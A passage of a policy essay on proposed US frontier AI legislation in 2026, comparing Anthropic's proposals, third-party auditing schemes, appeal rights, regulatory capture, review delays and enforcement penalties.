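In early December the talks were still stuck. One House negotiator said lawmakers might not finish all 12 bills under negotiation, while a Senate negotiator was optimistic. The AI rules could also be dropped from a bill that otherwise passes. OpenAI has warned that the proposal would cause confusion (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). That complaint has some merit for a developer that already faces different duties in California, New York and Illinois.

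### What a federal law might do

Anthropic has made several proposals for a national law, and they differ in strength.

| Proposal | Who examines the model or company? | Who could stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | At least one qualified independent evaluator, which publishes a review | The government |
| Anthropic's draft bill, leaked in October 2026 | Evaluators, who need no licence | A court, if the government shows an imminent catastrophic risk |
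| Dario Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Outside testers, and evaluators working inside the company | The government, which could block risky training |
| *Frontier AI Auditing*, January 2026 | Accredited private auditors | Nobody new |

In June, Amodei called for compulsory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The accompanying framework, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would have the independent evaluator review the company's own tests and risk reports. Such a review can catch a bad test but may not reveal risks the company never thought to test for.

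The draft bill that Politico published in October was milder. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than legislation already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws. In June, according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic had wanted those laws to stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its own proposal. Anthropic said the draft's wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

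Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, returns to the idea of stronger powers. It proposes letting the government block risky training and waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

Anthropic's critics do not have an obviously tougher bill that they all support. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has worked with Republicans on AI legislation that some Democrats and advocacy groups say would fail to rein in the companies, according to WBUR's *Rep. Lori Trahan is working across the aisle on AI regulation* (2026).

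The four assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* indicate how far to trust an audit, but they don't specify what anyone should do about a bad result. Brundage and colleagues want boards, executives and sometimes regulators to see the full report, while the public gets a summary. Government buyers could require audits, and insurers could use them to decide what to cover. A developer with a poor audit might therefore lose customers even if no official blocked its model.

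A law could combine the two approaches, for example by requiring the second assurance level for the leading companies and giving a regulator power to act on what the auditors find.

### Who pays, and who may appeal

The developer usually chooses and pays the evaluator. Anthropic's June framework and the Massachusetts provision both work this way, although Anthropic also asks governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and ensure they are funded. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay evaluators. They also propose an overseer of auditors, modelled on the American body that supervises the auditors of listed companies. The overseer could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve the overseer's standards.

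Transparency Coalition expects reputation to keep auditors honest. It cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books and collapsed as a result. The example also supports having an overseer, since the risk of collapse did not stop the firm from approving the books.

A right of appeal matters because tests can be wrong. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the civil liberties group CDT, warns that tests that measure what assessors intend are notoriously hard to build. The UK institute's Zero Energy test, for example, accidentally gave models a head start. If the institute's score had automatically triggered a ban, OpenAI would have had a fair reason to contest it.

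Whether a block comes before or after the court's ruling determines who bears the risk in the meantime. Suppose a court takes 60 days to settle a dispute. Under Anthropic's leaked draft, the government has to win in court before it can block a model, so a dangerous model could be on sale for those 60 days. If a regulator could block the model at once and the company appealed afterwards, a harmless model could be off the market for the same time. For a model that might help cause mass deaths, wrongly blocking it is much less harmful than wrongly leaving it on sale. A temporary block that expires unless a court renews it would limit the developer's losses.

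Testers may need a way to appeal too. If managers ignore an evaluator's warning, the developer's right to go to court does little to help the evaluator. The AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators can speak directly to the board would help, as would a duty to tell a regulator about the most serious findings. For private audits, Brundage and colleagues propose a lighter protection for developers, who could correct factual errors before publication but not influence the conclusions.

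### Capture, delay and weak enforcement

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape their regulator's rules to suit themselves. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the phrase for Amodei's November plan. The worry is reasonable, because a large company can afford compulsory tests more easily than a new rival can.

Revenue thresholds such as New York's reduce much of this concern because they exempt small firms. Anthropic also disagrees with Google and OpenAI over the Massachusetts proposal, which makes a common plot among the large companies less likely. The leaked draft is better evidence for Sacks's suspicion than the November plan, because the draft would have made a model harder to block and weakened some state laws. Such clauses would be easier to spot if several companies, states and independent groups commented on a bill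 in public.

Delay is a more serious problem for some proposals than for others. Anthropic released three generations of models in about ten weeks in the autumn of 2026. Evaluators who came every four months could have visited in late August and returned in late December, after all three were on sale. An annual audit would be even less useful for judging a particular model, though it would be better suited to a company's procedures, which change more slowly. Brundage and colleagues propose adding reviews after major releases and incidents, and having findings expire when the facts behind them change.

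A waiting period also gives rivals abroad time to catch up if they ignore it. The UK institute estimated that open models trailed closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, so a 90-day wait could use up about two-fifths to three-quarters of that lead. But Amodei's wait would apply before a company uses a much stronger model to help build its successor. The company could still sell its existing models during the wait, and testers would have more time to work.

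A deadline would assure developers that a review will end, but it can make the review meaningless if the model goes on sale automatically when testers run late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, under which evaluators could not block a release and a developer could ship once the deadline had passed. The institute also points out that the blueprint does not set out the order in which its duties must be met. For example, Congress could order an audit, but someone would have to write the standards and train the auditors before it could begin.

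Enforcement is the weakest part of the laws already passed. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. For the smallest company the law covers, with $500 million in annual revenue, that is less than one day's revenue. A company that expected to earn more than the fine by launching a day early would have no financial reason to wait. Anthropic's June proposal would be a much stronger deterrent because it would tie penalties to global revenue and raise them for repeated violations.

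Larger fines would achieve little if regulators could not tell when a company had broken the rules. Tech Policy Press's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that there is no real enforcement if the only experts able to audit these systems work for the companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* proposes that institutions with a record of serving the public run the tests, and suggests pairing a body like RAND, which can do classified research, with a civil liberties group. It concedes that no institution, public or private, has yet evaluated frontier models at scale.

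Legislators can give a regulator the power to act on test results before the tests are perfect. They could begin with findings that are hard to dispute, such as a model repeatedly breaking into a well-defended network. The regulator could then require a repair and a retest before release, and ban the model outright only if it fails again.
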